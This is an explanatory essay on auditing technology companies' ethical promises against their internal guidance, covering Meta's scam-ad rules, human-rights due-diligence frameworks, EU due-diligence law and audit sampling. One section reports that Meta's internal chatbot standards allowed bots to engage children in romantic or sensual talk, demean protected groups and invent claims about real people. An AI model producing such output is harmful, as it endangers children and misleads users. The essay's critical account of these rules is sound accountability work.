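# Independent audits of technology companies' ethical commitments against their internal guidance

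## What is the difference between what a company promises and what it tells its staff?

Large technology companies publish commitments on human rights, safety and ethics, including promises to protect children, respect privacy and keep fraud off their platforms. AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A stated commitment is a published promise about conduct. The people who moderate posts, approve advertisements or train chatbots usually work from operational guidance instead, meaning internal rules, procedures, instructions and tool settings that outsiders hardly ever see.

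A company's internal guidance can differ from its commitments, and what staff do can differ from the guidance. An independent audit is one way to look for these gaps. An auditor that neither works for the company nor depends on the result examines the company against set criteria. Accountants have done this with company finances for well over a century. Auditing ethical promises is much newer, and the promises are much vaguer than a balance sheet.

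### From principle to conduct

A company's principle goes through several steps before it affects anyone. Lawyers and policy staff turn it into a policy, a set of rules on what the company does and doesn't allow. Operations teams turn the policy into procedures for handling particular cases. Trainers and engineers turn the procedures into worked examples and software, with thresholds that somebody has to choose. Incentives, meaning targets, budgets and the known wishes of the boss, then affect which rule staff follow when two conflict. The last step is the company's actual conduct. At each step someone interprets the one before, so the principle's meaning can change at any of them.

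Reuters obtained an unusual quantity of Meta's internal documents on scam advertising, which make it possible to compare the company's public position with its written policy, procedures, incentives and results. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reports, which won a Pulitzer. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone says the company aggressively fights fraud and does not want scams on its platforms. The written policy was narrower. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the rules; the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Under Meta's procedures, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before the company blocked it. Meta's software banned an advertiser only when it estimated the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more, and Meta charged suspected scammers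 below that threshold higher rates. A February 2025 document barred the vetting team from actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million over half a year. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

Stone disputed much of this. He said the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But even on Meta's account, nobody could work out the 95% threshold from its public position. A high threshold may be justified, since a lower one would ban more honest advertisers, but setting it in software was still a decision by Meta about how much fraud to tolerate.

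Gaps come in four kinds, and Meta's documents contain an example of each:

1. Guidance is missing. Meta staff found $250,000 of scam crypto ads from an account posing as Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag it.
2. Guidance contradicts the principle. Meta says its policies prohibit content that sexualizes children, while its internal chatbot rules permitted romantic conversation with them.
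3. The company keeps an exception from the public. Some big-spending advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.
4. Guidance exists but staff do not use it. A 2023 document indicates that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports of scam messages.

(Stone said Meta removed the Canadian ads for other reasons.) Of the four, only the contradiction can be found by comparing the public and internal texts alone, as happened with the chatbot rules.

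### Meta's chatbot standards

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News reprinted the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The report described more than 200 pages of rules on what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The rules covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

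The standards permitted chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. They also permitted chatbots to praise a child's attractiveness, including in an example involving an eight-year-old. The limit Reuters quoted was a ban on describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, which as worded did not cover children aged 13 to 17. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics, and they let a chatbot produce false claims about real people if it added a disclaimer. The document included a caveat that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable output. That caveat is fair for a document that sets outer limits, but it does little to address the objection that the limits themselves were too permissive.

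Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Stone said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said the policies prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta removed the passages on romantic role play with children after Reuters sent its questions. It had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the updated document, so outsiders could not verify the correction.

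Stone's statement, as Reuters printed it, does not identify the policies he meant, so it is unclear which text to compare with Meta's standards. Senator Edward Markey pointed out a firmer contradiction in his letter to the company: Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms, yet the standards repeatedly used children in their examples.

Meta's statement does not make clear how the "error" got past three departments and an ethicist. Perhaps nobody read every example in the 200 pages carefully, or perhaps the reviewers read the passage and thought it acceptable. These two problems would need quite different remedies.

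Later disclosures suggest that at least some staff had foreseen problems. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes a court filing, made public in January 2026, containing internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot companions that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be less restrictive than staff had proposed.

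This evidence is secondhand, since the documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and pointed out that the same messages show Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots kept from younger users. Still, the messages fit what two people told Reuters, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. They said Zuckerberg was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that. If their account is right, the problem came at least partly from incentives, and deleting a few examples from the rulebook would not have fixed it.

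Official action began the day after the report, when Hawley (2025) announced in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that the Senate subcommittee he chairs would investigate both the products and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. In a New Mexico court case that covered much more than chatbots, a jury ordered Meta in March 2026 to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users. On August 6 Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and a five-year decree. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the decree requires Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate such interactions with a child. The order protects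 only children in New Mexico and sets Meta no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026).

Three weeks later, a coalition of 51 attorneys general settled a separate case with Meta for up to $17 billion, over features that they said drove compulsive use by children and teenagers. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that the court entered the judgment on August 26, the day the settlement was announced. The terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a ban on misleading statements about safety features and the appointment of an independent auditor, who will check compliance for five years according to Fortune (2026). The listed terms do not mention chatbots, so the auditor may have no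 chatbot rule to check. New Mexico, the one state with explicit rules on romantic chatbots, did not join the settlement. Its attorney general considers the settlement weaker than his own state's order, which faces a possible appeal.

### The vocabulary of an audit

Audit criteria are the testable statements against which an auditor judges the evidence. Some of the settlement's terms could serve as criteria as they stand. For example, Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which an auditor can check from the timestamps in the log of reports. Another term requires "robust" age assurance, which an auditor cannot test until someone decides how many under-13s may get past it. Most published ethical principles are more like the age-assurance term than the six-hour rule.

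Evidence is whatever bears on whether the company meets a criterion. It includes documents, system logs, tool settings, samples of past decisions, interviews and tests that auditors run themselves. A hundred decisions that the auditor draws at random from the full log are much better evidence than a hundred that the company chooses.

An auditor's independence depends on their relationship to the company. Internal auditors are employees who examine other parts of the company, usually for its board. They know the systems and can be blunt. In April 2025, for example, an internal review at Meta concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and the public seldom reads their findings. External auditors are more independent, but their findings can also stay private. A consultant Meta once hired warned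 that the company's "own behaviour and policies" were fostering corruption in the Chinese advertising market, and the public learned of this only because Reuters obtained the documents.

An audit opinion also comes with a level of confidence. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that Meta missed the six-hour target. Reasonable assurance takes more testing and lets the auditor state that Meta met the target, though not with certainty, because auditors test only a sample. Press releases tend to describe both levels as "independently audited".

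The last two terms describe controls, the arrangements a company relies on to keep a promise. Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if everyone followed it. Operating effectiveness is whether people and systems did follow it over some period. For example, the settlement includes a default block on under-18s using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. The block is weak in design if a 15-year-old can escape it by registering as an adult, and weak in operation if it is well designed but failed to switch on for a tenth of accounts in October. Meta's chatbot standards failed on design, since a contractor who followed them exactly would have trained a chatbot to break the company's stated policy. The inconsistent enforcement that Stone admitted to is an operating failure, which rewriting the standards would not fix.

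According to PBS, Meta's new auditor will assess how the company implements the safety features and how effective they are. An auditor usually calls a control effective if it does what its designers specified, but a parent will more likely take the word to mean that children are better off. For example, a time limit could work as specified without making children better off.

### Assessments, investigations and rankings

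People often use "audit" for three other kinds of exercise. One is a human-rights impact assessment, which developed around the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and examines how one product, market or decision affects people's rights. An assessment of Meta's companion chatbots would examine how they affect teenagers, regardless of what the company's internal rules permit. An assessor can find serious harm even when staff followed every rule and an auditor with poor criteria reports full compliance.

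An investigation starts from a suspicion and tries to establish who did what. In his letter to Meta, Hawley demanded every draft, redline and final version of the standards, the guidelines for evaluators, the known gaps and exceptions, the drafts of public statements, and documents showing who decided on each change, when and why. He also told Meta to preserve text messages and personal devices. An auditor would normally examine only a sample of this material and would have little interest in blame. Still, the letter is a good list of where operational guidance is kept, and an auditor could reasonably start from it.

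Public rankings compare companies from the outside. The best known in this field, Ranking Digital Rights, uses published information to score large technology and telecommunications companies on their policies and practices affecting privacy and free expression. Anyone can check a score, companies cannot refuse to take part, and a poor result can shame a company into publishing more. But this method cannot assess confidential rules. If someone had ranked chatbot policies this way in July 2025, Meta would have earned credit for a published ban on sexualized role play with minors, even though its confidential internal standards contained contrary instructions.

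Companies can also alter the public record that outsiders rely on. Meta runs a searchable public library of its advertisements, which regulators use to look for scams. Documents in the Reuters reports reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes show that Meta staff repeated the searches regulators were likely to make and deleted the scams they found, until they could go days without finding one. Each deletion helped users a little, but a regulator who judged Meta by those searches would have thought the platform had fewer scams than it did.

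Willison (2025), a commentator on AI, called Meta's decision to keep its chatbot standards confidential understandable, but also frustrating because such documents are among the best available accounts of how these systems should behave. If companies published them, outsiders could do much of the comparison between promises and guidance without special access. They would still need the logs to find out whether anyone followed the rules.

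## What do human-rights due-diligence frameworks require a company to do?

When a technology company publishes a human-rights policy, it usually promises to follow the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which contains 31 principles and an official commentary. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed them over six years as the UN's special representative on business and human rights, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not local law requires it. The principles create no new legal obligations, but an auditor can use them to assess a company that has publicly promised to follow them.

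Most of what a company should do under the principles is part of human-rights due diligence, the continuing process by which it finds, prevents, tracks and reports its effects on human rights. This process protects other people, whereas ordinary business due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before signing a deal, protects the buyer. A company can make human-rights due diligence part of its general risk management, but only if it considers risks to the people it affects as well as risks to itself.

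### The UN principles on policy, checking and remedy

Under Principle 15, a company should have a policy commitment, a due-diligence process and a way to put right any harm it causes or contributes to. According to the commentary, it needs these to "know and show" that it respects human rights.

Under Principle 16, the company's most senior level should approve the policy commitment. The policy should draw on relevant expertise and state what the company expects of its staff and business partners, and the company should publish it. Under Principle 16(e), the policy should also be "reflected in operational policies and procedures necessary to embed it throughout the business enterprise".

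This clause is the most important one in the document for an audit. A company that promises to follow the Guiding Principles thereby promises that its operational guidance will match its stated commitments. That promise is reason enough for an auditor to compare the two, and if they differ, the company has failed to meet a standard it chose for itself.

The commentary applies the same idea to financial and performance incentives, purchasing and lobbying. It can therefore cover budget instructions that few people would classify as human-rights matters, such as Meta's revenue limit on its advertising vetting team. A company with an excellent fraud policy and procedures could still fall short of Principle 16(e) because of a figure in a planning document.

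Principle 16(e) is a loose audit criterion, though, because two reasonable people could disagree about whether a rulebook that bans hate speech but makes an exception for demeaning statements "reflects" a commitment to equality. The company should publish its policy, but the principle does not require it to publish its procedures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company has met Principle 16(e) unless it shows them the procedures or somebody leaks them.

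Principle 17 describes due diligence as an ongoing process of assessing harm, acting on the findings, tracking the response and communicating it. How much a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. If its staff hand a dissident's messages to the secret police, the company has at least contributed to any abuse that follows, and under Principle 19 it should stop and use its influence to limit the remaining harm. Suppose instead that it only sold the police the database software they used to find the dissident. If that product is its only link to the abuse, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The commentary counts state bodies among a company's business relationships, so the principles extend to what a government customer does with technology after buying it.

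A company should assess human-rights risks before it launches a product or changes a policy, and periodically afterwards. Under Principle 18, it should consult the people it may affect, or credible experts if it can't reach them. Principle 19 also requires it to make someone at the right level responsible for each problem, with a budget that allows them to respond. Meta's staff seem to have identified some of the risks when they warned about chatbots posing as minors, but by their account the company failed to act on them.

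Under Principle 20, a company should track whether its response to a harm is working, using suitable numbers and other indicators, as well as feedback from inside and outside the company, including from the people affected. The commentary suggests staff reviews, surveys, audits and complaint channels. This is the part of the principles closest to operating effectiveness. However, the company does the tracking itself, and Principle 20 does not require the tracker to be independent. Outside feedback is the main safeguard, and it helps only if the company takes it seriously, which Meta apparently did not do with most valid user reports of scam messages.

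Under Principle 21, companies that pose risks of severe harm should report formally on how they deal with them, in enough detail for readers to judge whether the response is adequate. The principle also protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality", which is the reason a company would most likely give for withholding its internal rules. According to the commentary, independent verification of human-rights reporting "can strengthen its content and credibility". Verification is therefore optional and applies to the report, so a verifier could truthfully confirm that a company trained 4,000 moderators last year without reading the rules it trained them on.

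Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. A company that is only linked to the harm, as in the database software example, does not have to provide a remedy itself, although it may choose to help.

### One privacy promise taken through the OECD's six steps

In 2018, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, turned these ideas into a six-step procedure in its general guidance for companies. The steps are easiest to follow with a single commitment, such as "we protect users' privacy against unlawful government demands". Companies in the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that arranges outside assessments of its members, make similar promises. The OECD lets companies organise their own paperwork, but each step should produce a document of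 roughly the following kind.

1. Embed the commitment in policies and management systems. The board approves a privacy policy, and the legal department writes a manual for the staff who receive government demands. The manual sets out what a valid demand looks like, who may approve a disclosure, and what to do when a police officer claims an emergency at two in the morning.
2. Identify and assess the harm. This produces a risk assessment for each country and product, covering what data the company holds, which authorities ask for it, and what could happen to the people concerned.
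3. Stop, prevent or reduce the harm. The company writes an action plan with deadlines, a budget and a named person for each measure. It might keep less data, move servers out of a country, or have a second lawyer review any demand about a journalist.
4. Track implementation and results. Staff keep a log of every demand, with its legal basis, what the authority wanted, what the company gave and who approved it. Somebody regularly checks a sample of the decisions.
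5. Communicate how the company deals with the harm. The usual document is a public transparency report, with the number of demands from each country and how often the company complied.
6. Provide or cooperate in a remedy. For each wrongful disclosure there should be a case file recording how the mistake happened, whether the company told the user, and what it did for them.

The hardest question is what "unlawful" means, which the manual has to define because the public promise doesn't. If the manual treats any demand approved by a local court as lawful, staff can follow all six steps and still hand over a blogger who insulted a king. Under Principle 23, a company facing conflicting requirements should honour internationally recognised human rights as far as it can and be able to demonstrate its efforts. On that reading, staff should at least challenge or narrow the demand. Most users would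 probably assume that "unlawful" also covers demands that violate international human rights. A company that uses the narrower meaning internally has a gap between its promise and its guidance, even if every employee follows the manual.

Other gaps appear only when someone compares the documents. The manual may require a court order while the log shows forty disclosures made on the basis of an email. Or staff may record emergency requests in a different system, so the transparency report omits them. Remedy is the weakest step in this example because the company can't retrieve data from a police force, and the law may forbid it to tell the user about the disclosure.

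### The OECD's guidance for AI

The OECD has since applied its approach to AI. Two of its committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026), and the organisation released it at the India AI Impact Summit. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives the publication date as 19 February. The guidance is meant to help companies carry out the existing recommendations in the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises and its AI principles.

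The main addition in the OECD's guidance on responsible AI is to spread responsibility along the whole AI value chain. It covers companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI website, also addresses investors. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applicants should therefore do its own due diligence and not rely only on the developer's, and the developer still has responsibilities after the sale. The OECD also aims to make its process compatible with other national and international frameworks for managing AI risk, so that a company could use much of the same work for several of them. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a page from AusNCP, the Australian government office that promotes the OECD guidelines, mentions a plan for an online tool in mid-2026 to help companies compare the frameworks.

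AusNCP calls the text the most comprehensive AI risk management guidance available. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that lobbied for stronger wording, considers it useful but is disappointed that it fails to identify many of AI's human and environmental risks. A company is more likely to skip a risk that the guidance doesn't name, and an auditor will find it harder to object. The guidance is also voluntary. People can complain about a company to a national contact point such as AusNCP, but these offices mostly mediate and cannot order compensation.

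### The laws that make due diligence compulsory

France was the first country to impose a general duty of this kind on large companies, through its 2017 duty of vigilance law. Germany followed with a supply chain act in 2021. The EU adopted a directive on corporate sustainability due diligence in 2024. In early 2026, before any company had to comply, the EU cut the directive back sharply through a package known as Omnibus I.

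| | French duty of vigilance | German supply chain act | EU directive as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Based in France, with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover; non-EU companies with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
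| Dates | In force since 2017 | In force since 2023, with the 1,000-employee threshold since 2024 | Countries must pass laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029 |
| Public enforcement | Court orders to comply | Federal supervision, with fines of up to 2% of turnover for large companies | National supervision, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Liability to victims | Yes, under ordinary French civil law | None created by the act itself | Left to each country's law |
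| Use after sale | Law names subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, not customers | Supply chain ends at delivery to the end customer | Downstream duties cover only distribution, transport and storage |

The EU thresholds were much lower in the original directive, at 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The European Union's amending law, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), gives the burden on companies and the greater influence of the very largest firms as reasons for raising them. A company must meet the new thresholds for two years running. Separate, lower turnover thresholds apply to franchises and licences.

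The employee threshold can exempt EU-based AI developers that earn a great deal with few staff. An independent German developer with 2,000 employees would fall outside the directive whatever its turnover, while an American developer of the same size would be covered once its EU turnover stayed above €1.5 billion for two years. Meta, Google and Microsoft are well above that figure.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), as consolidated after the amendments, places obligations on companies within its scope that are closely related to the UN principles. A company must have a due-diligence policy with a code of conduct that applies throughout the company and its subsidiaries. It must describe how it builds due diligence into its other policies and how it verifies compliance with the code. It must review the policy at least every two years and keep records of its due diligence,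 with supporting evidence, for at least five years. These provisions amount to a legal version of Principle 16(e), and the records would be useful to an auditor. National supervisors will also have the power to demand information and investigate, which no voluntary framework offers.

None of the three laws covers customers as the UN principles do. The EU directive covers a company's downstream business partners only when they distribute, transport or store a product on its behalf. It also excludes products under EU export controls, which cover some surveillance technology, once a government has authorised the export. A firm that sells face-recognition software to a foreign police force would have to do little under these downstream rules, even though the danger lies in how the police use the software.

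Online services may be different, because the directive also applies to a company's own operations. Meta runs its own apps, so its decisions about what a chatbot may tell a child are arguably part of its operations, as is a cloud company's decision to give the police data from its own servers. A lawyer could try to extend this argument to products, since a company also designs its software itself. The directive lists changes to "design and distribution practices" among the measures a company may have to take, and it counts people directly affected by a company's products among its stakeholders. But no court has ruled on this, and the narrow wording on downstream partners suggests that lawmakers did not want companies to answer for everything their customers do. The French law, which covers risks from a company's own activities without mentioning customers, is similarly unclear.

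France and Germany may also scale back their laws. The amended directive lets countries adjust their existing due-diligence laws, particularly their scope, to match it, so France and Germany could raise their thresholds to the EU's level. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill that would abolish the annual reports companies must file under the supply chain act and limit fines to serious breaches.

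### Does due diligence reward paperwork?

Critics object that due diligence rewards a company for having a process, even if the process changes nothing. Legal scholars call this cosmetic compliance. Kimberly Krawiec made the argument in 2003 about compliance programmes in American companies, and Ingrid Landau applied it to human-rights due diligence in 2019. Judges and regulators cannot easily observe what happens inside a company, so they look at policies, training records and risk assessments, and companies respond by producing more of them. The UN commentary itself suggests that due diligence may help a company answer legal claims by showing that it took every reasonable step, but warns companies not to expect automatic protection.

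In the privacy example, a company could have a complete policy, manual, risk assessment, action plan, log and transparency report, and still give the police nearly everything they ask for. Its report would look better than that of a small company that refuses bad demands but keeps no records.

Defenders of due diligence reply that liability and outside verification correct the problem of companies producing paperwork without preventing harm. If victims can sue over actual harm, extensive documentation does little to protect a company unless the work behind it prevented some harm. An independent verifier can also examine the company's decisions as well as its documents.

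A French case suggests that judges can tell a serious plan from a vague one, at least when a determined union sues. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the French postal company, to improve its vigilance plan after a trade union sued over conditions at its subcontractors. The court considered the company's map of risks too general to be useful, but it declined to impose the specific measures the union wanted. An appeal court upheld the order in June 2025. A critic would say the order only required more paperwork.

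Liability for damage should work better because it starts from the victim's injury, but the 2026 amendments weakened it by removing the EU-wide liability rule. A victim now has to find a basis for the claim in national law, and the German act doesn't create such a claim. If a court holds the company liable for failing in its due diligence, the victim has a right to full compensation. Companies also have more room to miss harms. They may begin with a general survey of where harm is likely, using only information reasonably available to them. According to the preamble to the amending directive, a company might comply in full, overlook a harm, and face no penalty under the directive for it.

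Liability can also make a company's records less candid. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit may advise staff not to write down their doubts, and those doubts will then be missing from the documents an auditor later reviews. The five-year rule on keeping records helps a little, but it can't preserve what staff never wrote down.

Outside verification has a mixed history in older industries. In 2012 inspectors certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under an international labour standard, although its fire safety was far from adequate. A few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped inside. One disaster doesn't show that verification is useless, but it does show that people relying on an audit still need to ask what the auditor examined.

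The EU directive requires a third-party verifier to be completely independent of the company, free from conflicts of interest and accountable for the quality of its work. But the articles on preventing and ending harm mention such verifiers as a way to check whether a company's business partners are keeping their contractual promises, and even then the company may choose another method. A phone maker might send an independent inspector to its battery supplier but rely on employees to check its own staff. The directive also makes clear that using a verifier does not shield a company from liability.

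Other checks have become weaker. According to Accountancy Europe (2026), companies must now reassess at least every five years whether their measures work, instead of every year as the original directive required. They must still do so sooner if they have reason to think the measures are failing. They must consult affected people when they identify harms, write action plans and design remedies. They no longer have to consult them when they monitor results, but they must give due consideration to relevant information from those people. In a related law on sustainability reports, the EU has dropped its plan for reasonable assurance standards because of the cost to companies. Auditors will give those reports only limited assurance, under standards due by July 2027.

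For technology companies, the critics have the stronger argument for now, because the reply to them depends on victims being able to sue and outsiders being able to see the operating records, and current laws guarantee neither. National parliaments could still change that. The directive stops countries from adding to its rules on identifying harm, monitoring and reporting, but this restriction does not cover the article on a company's policy, its code of conduct and how it verifies compliance. A country therefore appears free to require an independent audit of a company's own code, and not just its suppliers', when it writes its national law, which it must do by July 2028.

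## How does an auditor test a published principle against internal guidance?

An auditor who agreed to check a company's own code of conduct would not have to invent a method. Accountants already audit many things besides financial accounts, including carbon emissions and anti-bribery procedures. Many of them work under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, a general standard from the international board that writes auditing rules. For a published principle, the work comes down to eight steps:

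1. Turn the principle into criteria that the company could fail.
2. List all the operational guidance in force.
3. Compare the guidance with the criteria, clause by clause.
4. Follow a few real decisions from start to finish.
5. Draw a random sample of cases and check each one.
6. Interview staff at several levels.
7. Grade the findings.
8. Form an opinion.

The steps overlap, and an auditor who hears about a new rulebook in an interview has to go back to the list.

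### Why "we respect privacy" is not a criterion

Under ISAE 3000, suitable audit criteria have five characteristics. The bare promise "we respect privacy" does badly on all of them.

- Relevance: criteria should produce information that helps the report's intended readers make decisions. Users care about privacy, but "the company respects it" doesn't help them decide whether to hand over their medical history.
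- Completeness: criteria should omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. The promise leaves out how long the company keeps data, which employees can look at it and when the police can get it.
- Reliability: different auditors should reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. One auditor might accept a disclosure that staff made on the basis of a police officer's email, while another called it a violation.
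- Neutrality: criteria should be free from bias. A company that decides what "respect" means after reading its own logs can choose a meaning that it satisfies.
- Understandability: the intended readers should be able to understand the criteria. Users and the company's lawyers probably understand this promise quite differently.

The IAASB also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests a test for vague regulations that works equally well on principles. The text is too vague if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared". "We respect privacy" fails this test because a company could describe the same year of police demands as a success or a failure for privacy without contradicting the principle. The auditor can't solve this by offering a weaker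 opinion, because ICAEW says that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

Somebody therefore has to break the principle down into criteria. When a law is too vague, ICAEW suggests that management write an explanation of how they applied it and why, which the auditor then uses alongside the law. This is practical, but with an ethical promise it lets the company weaken its own obligations. The IAASB offers some protection by treating criteria written for a single engagement as unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report, and by requiring that the intended readers be able to see them. It also considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if those readers helped to select the criteria. That is a good reason to show users' groups a draft of the criteria for a privacy promise before the audit starts.

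The table below breaks down three invented promises.

| Principle | Criterion | Document | Test | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We respect privacy | Staff give user data to police only on a court order, or in an emergency that a lawyer approves in writing | Legal manual and log of demands | Draw 299 disclosures at random and look for the order or approval | Staff made six disclosures on the basis of an email |
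| We respect privacy | The company deletes a user's data within 30 days of the user closing the account | Retention schedule and database settings | Close test accounts and search for their data on day 31 | The schedule sets 30 days, but the backup system keeps data for a year |
| We treat people fairly | Moderators apply the same rule to an insult whichever group it targets | Moderation rulebook and training examples | Give moderators pairs of posts that differ only in the group named | The rulebook has an exception for one group |
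| We are open about our products' limits | The public product page lists every serious failure that staff found before launch | Release checklist and internal test reports | Compare the test reports with the page | The page omits a failure that engineers recorded a month earlier |

Each criterion settles something the principle left open, so a critic could fairly object that the auditor has tested a 30-day rule and not privacy. If the auditor publishes the criterion with the opinion, a reader who thinks 30 days is too long can at least see the limit and dispute it.

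Auditors testing human-rights promises can get some help from Mazars, an accountancy firm, and Shift, a non-profit that specialises in business and human rights. Their *New Assurance Guidance Puts Human Rights at the Heart of Corporate Governance* (2017) introduced guidance for internal auditors who assess a company's human-rights performance and for external practitioners who assess its reporting. Its developers explained in the IFRS Foundation's *Understanding and managing human rights risks is a key element* that human-rights auditing could regain credibility only if it was based on auditors' existing professional standards. They added indicators to help auditors decide what evidence to look for, including evidence on whether a company's policies are appropriate. Because the external guidance covers reporting, an external auditor who wanted to compare a promise with internal rules would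 have to borrow from the guidance for internal auditors.

Standards for auditing sustainability reports have also become more specific. According to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's accountancy institute, ICPAK, audits had been inconsistent and hard to compare because auditors lacked specific guidance on sustainability. The new standard, ISSA 5000, builds on ISAE 3000 and is meant to correct this. It should help auditors check promises that a company covers in its sustainability report, but that report is unlikely to include a chatbot's rulebook.

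### Reading the rules and following a decision

The auditor needs to secure access before accepting the job. The IAASB suggests asking the company to acknowledge that it must provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything else the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to staff. For this kind of audit, the request should cover official manuals as well as training slides, worked examples, software thresholds, performance targets and the chat messages in which managers settle hard cases. The auditor records who owns each document, who uses it, when it was in force and which document prevails when two conflict. The dates matter because a company can change its public promise and its manual at different times.

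The auditor then finds every clause that bears on each criterion. Suppose the legal manual has three clauses relevant to the first criterion in the table, on police demands. Clause 4.1 requires a court order, which matches the criterion. Clause 4.4 lets any team leader approve an emergency disclosure without a lawyer, which is looser than the criterion. Clause 4.9 requires staff to answer emails from a list of "trusted agencies" within 24 hours and doesn't mention a court order. The auditor would record a match, a weaker rule and a probable contradiction, and ask who wrote clause 4.9 and whether the public knows about the list.

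Many differences are small changes in wording, such as "must" in the policy becoming "should" in the manual, or "users" becoming "registered users". The age limit in Meta's chatbot standards was one of these. A missing rule is harder to judge. If the manual has no rule on requests from foreign police, for example, there may be one in another document, or staff may be improvising.

Next, auditors do a walkthrough, in which they follow one real case from its arrival to the final decision, sitting with the staff who handled it and looking at the same screens. This often turns up guidance that no list included, such as a supervisor's spreadsheet of exceptions. A walkthrough shows how the process works in one case, but not how often the process fails.

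### How many cases are enough?

To find out how often staff break a rule, the auditor needs a random sample. Let *p* be the share of cases in which staff broke it. One case drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If staff broke the rule in 1% of cases, a sample of 60 has only about a 45% chance of including a violation. The auditor needs 299 cases for a 95% chance. If staff broke the rule in 5% of cases, 59 are enough. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the violation rate.

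An auditor who finds 60 clean cases has good evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but weak evidence that it is below 1%. The right sample size depends on what failure rate is acceptable. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the US, gives 5% "or possibly less" as a reasonable maximum when an auditor wants to rely heavily on a financial control. That is sensible in accounting, partly because a payment made without the required approval may still be proper. But if a company answers 40,000 police demands a year, a 5% failure rate means 2,000 mishandled demands, and some of the people affected may be in prison. An auditor of ethical promises will often need a much lower limit, and choosing it takes both ethical and technical judgment.

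Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should also examine individually any items for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. A privacy auditor might read every demand about a journalist and sample the rest. But auditing firms differ considerably in how they sample. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, in which Britain's audit regulator examined seven large firms, warned that different approaches can produce samples of very different size and composition. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "tested a sample" alone.

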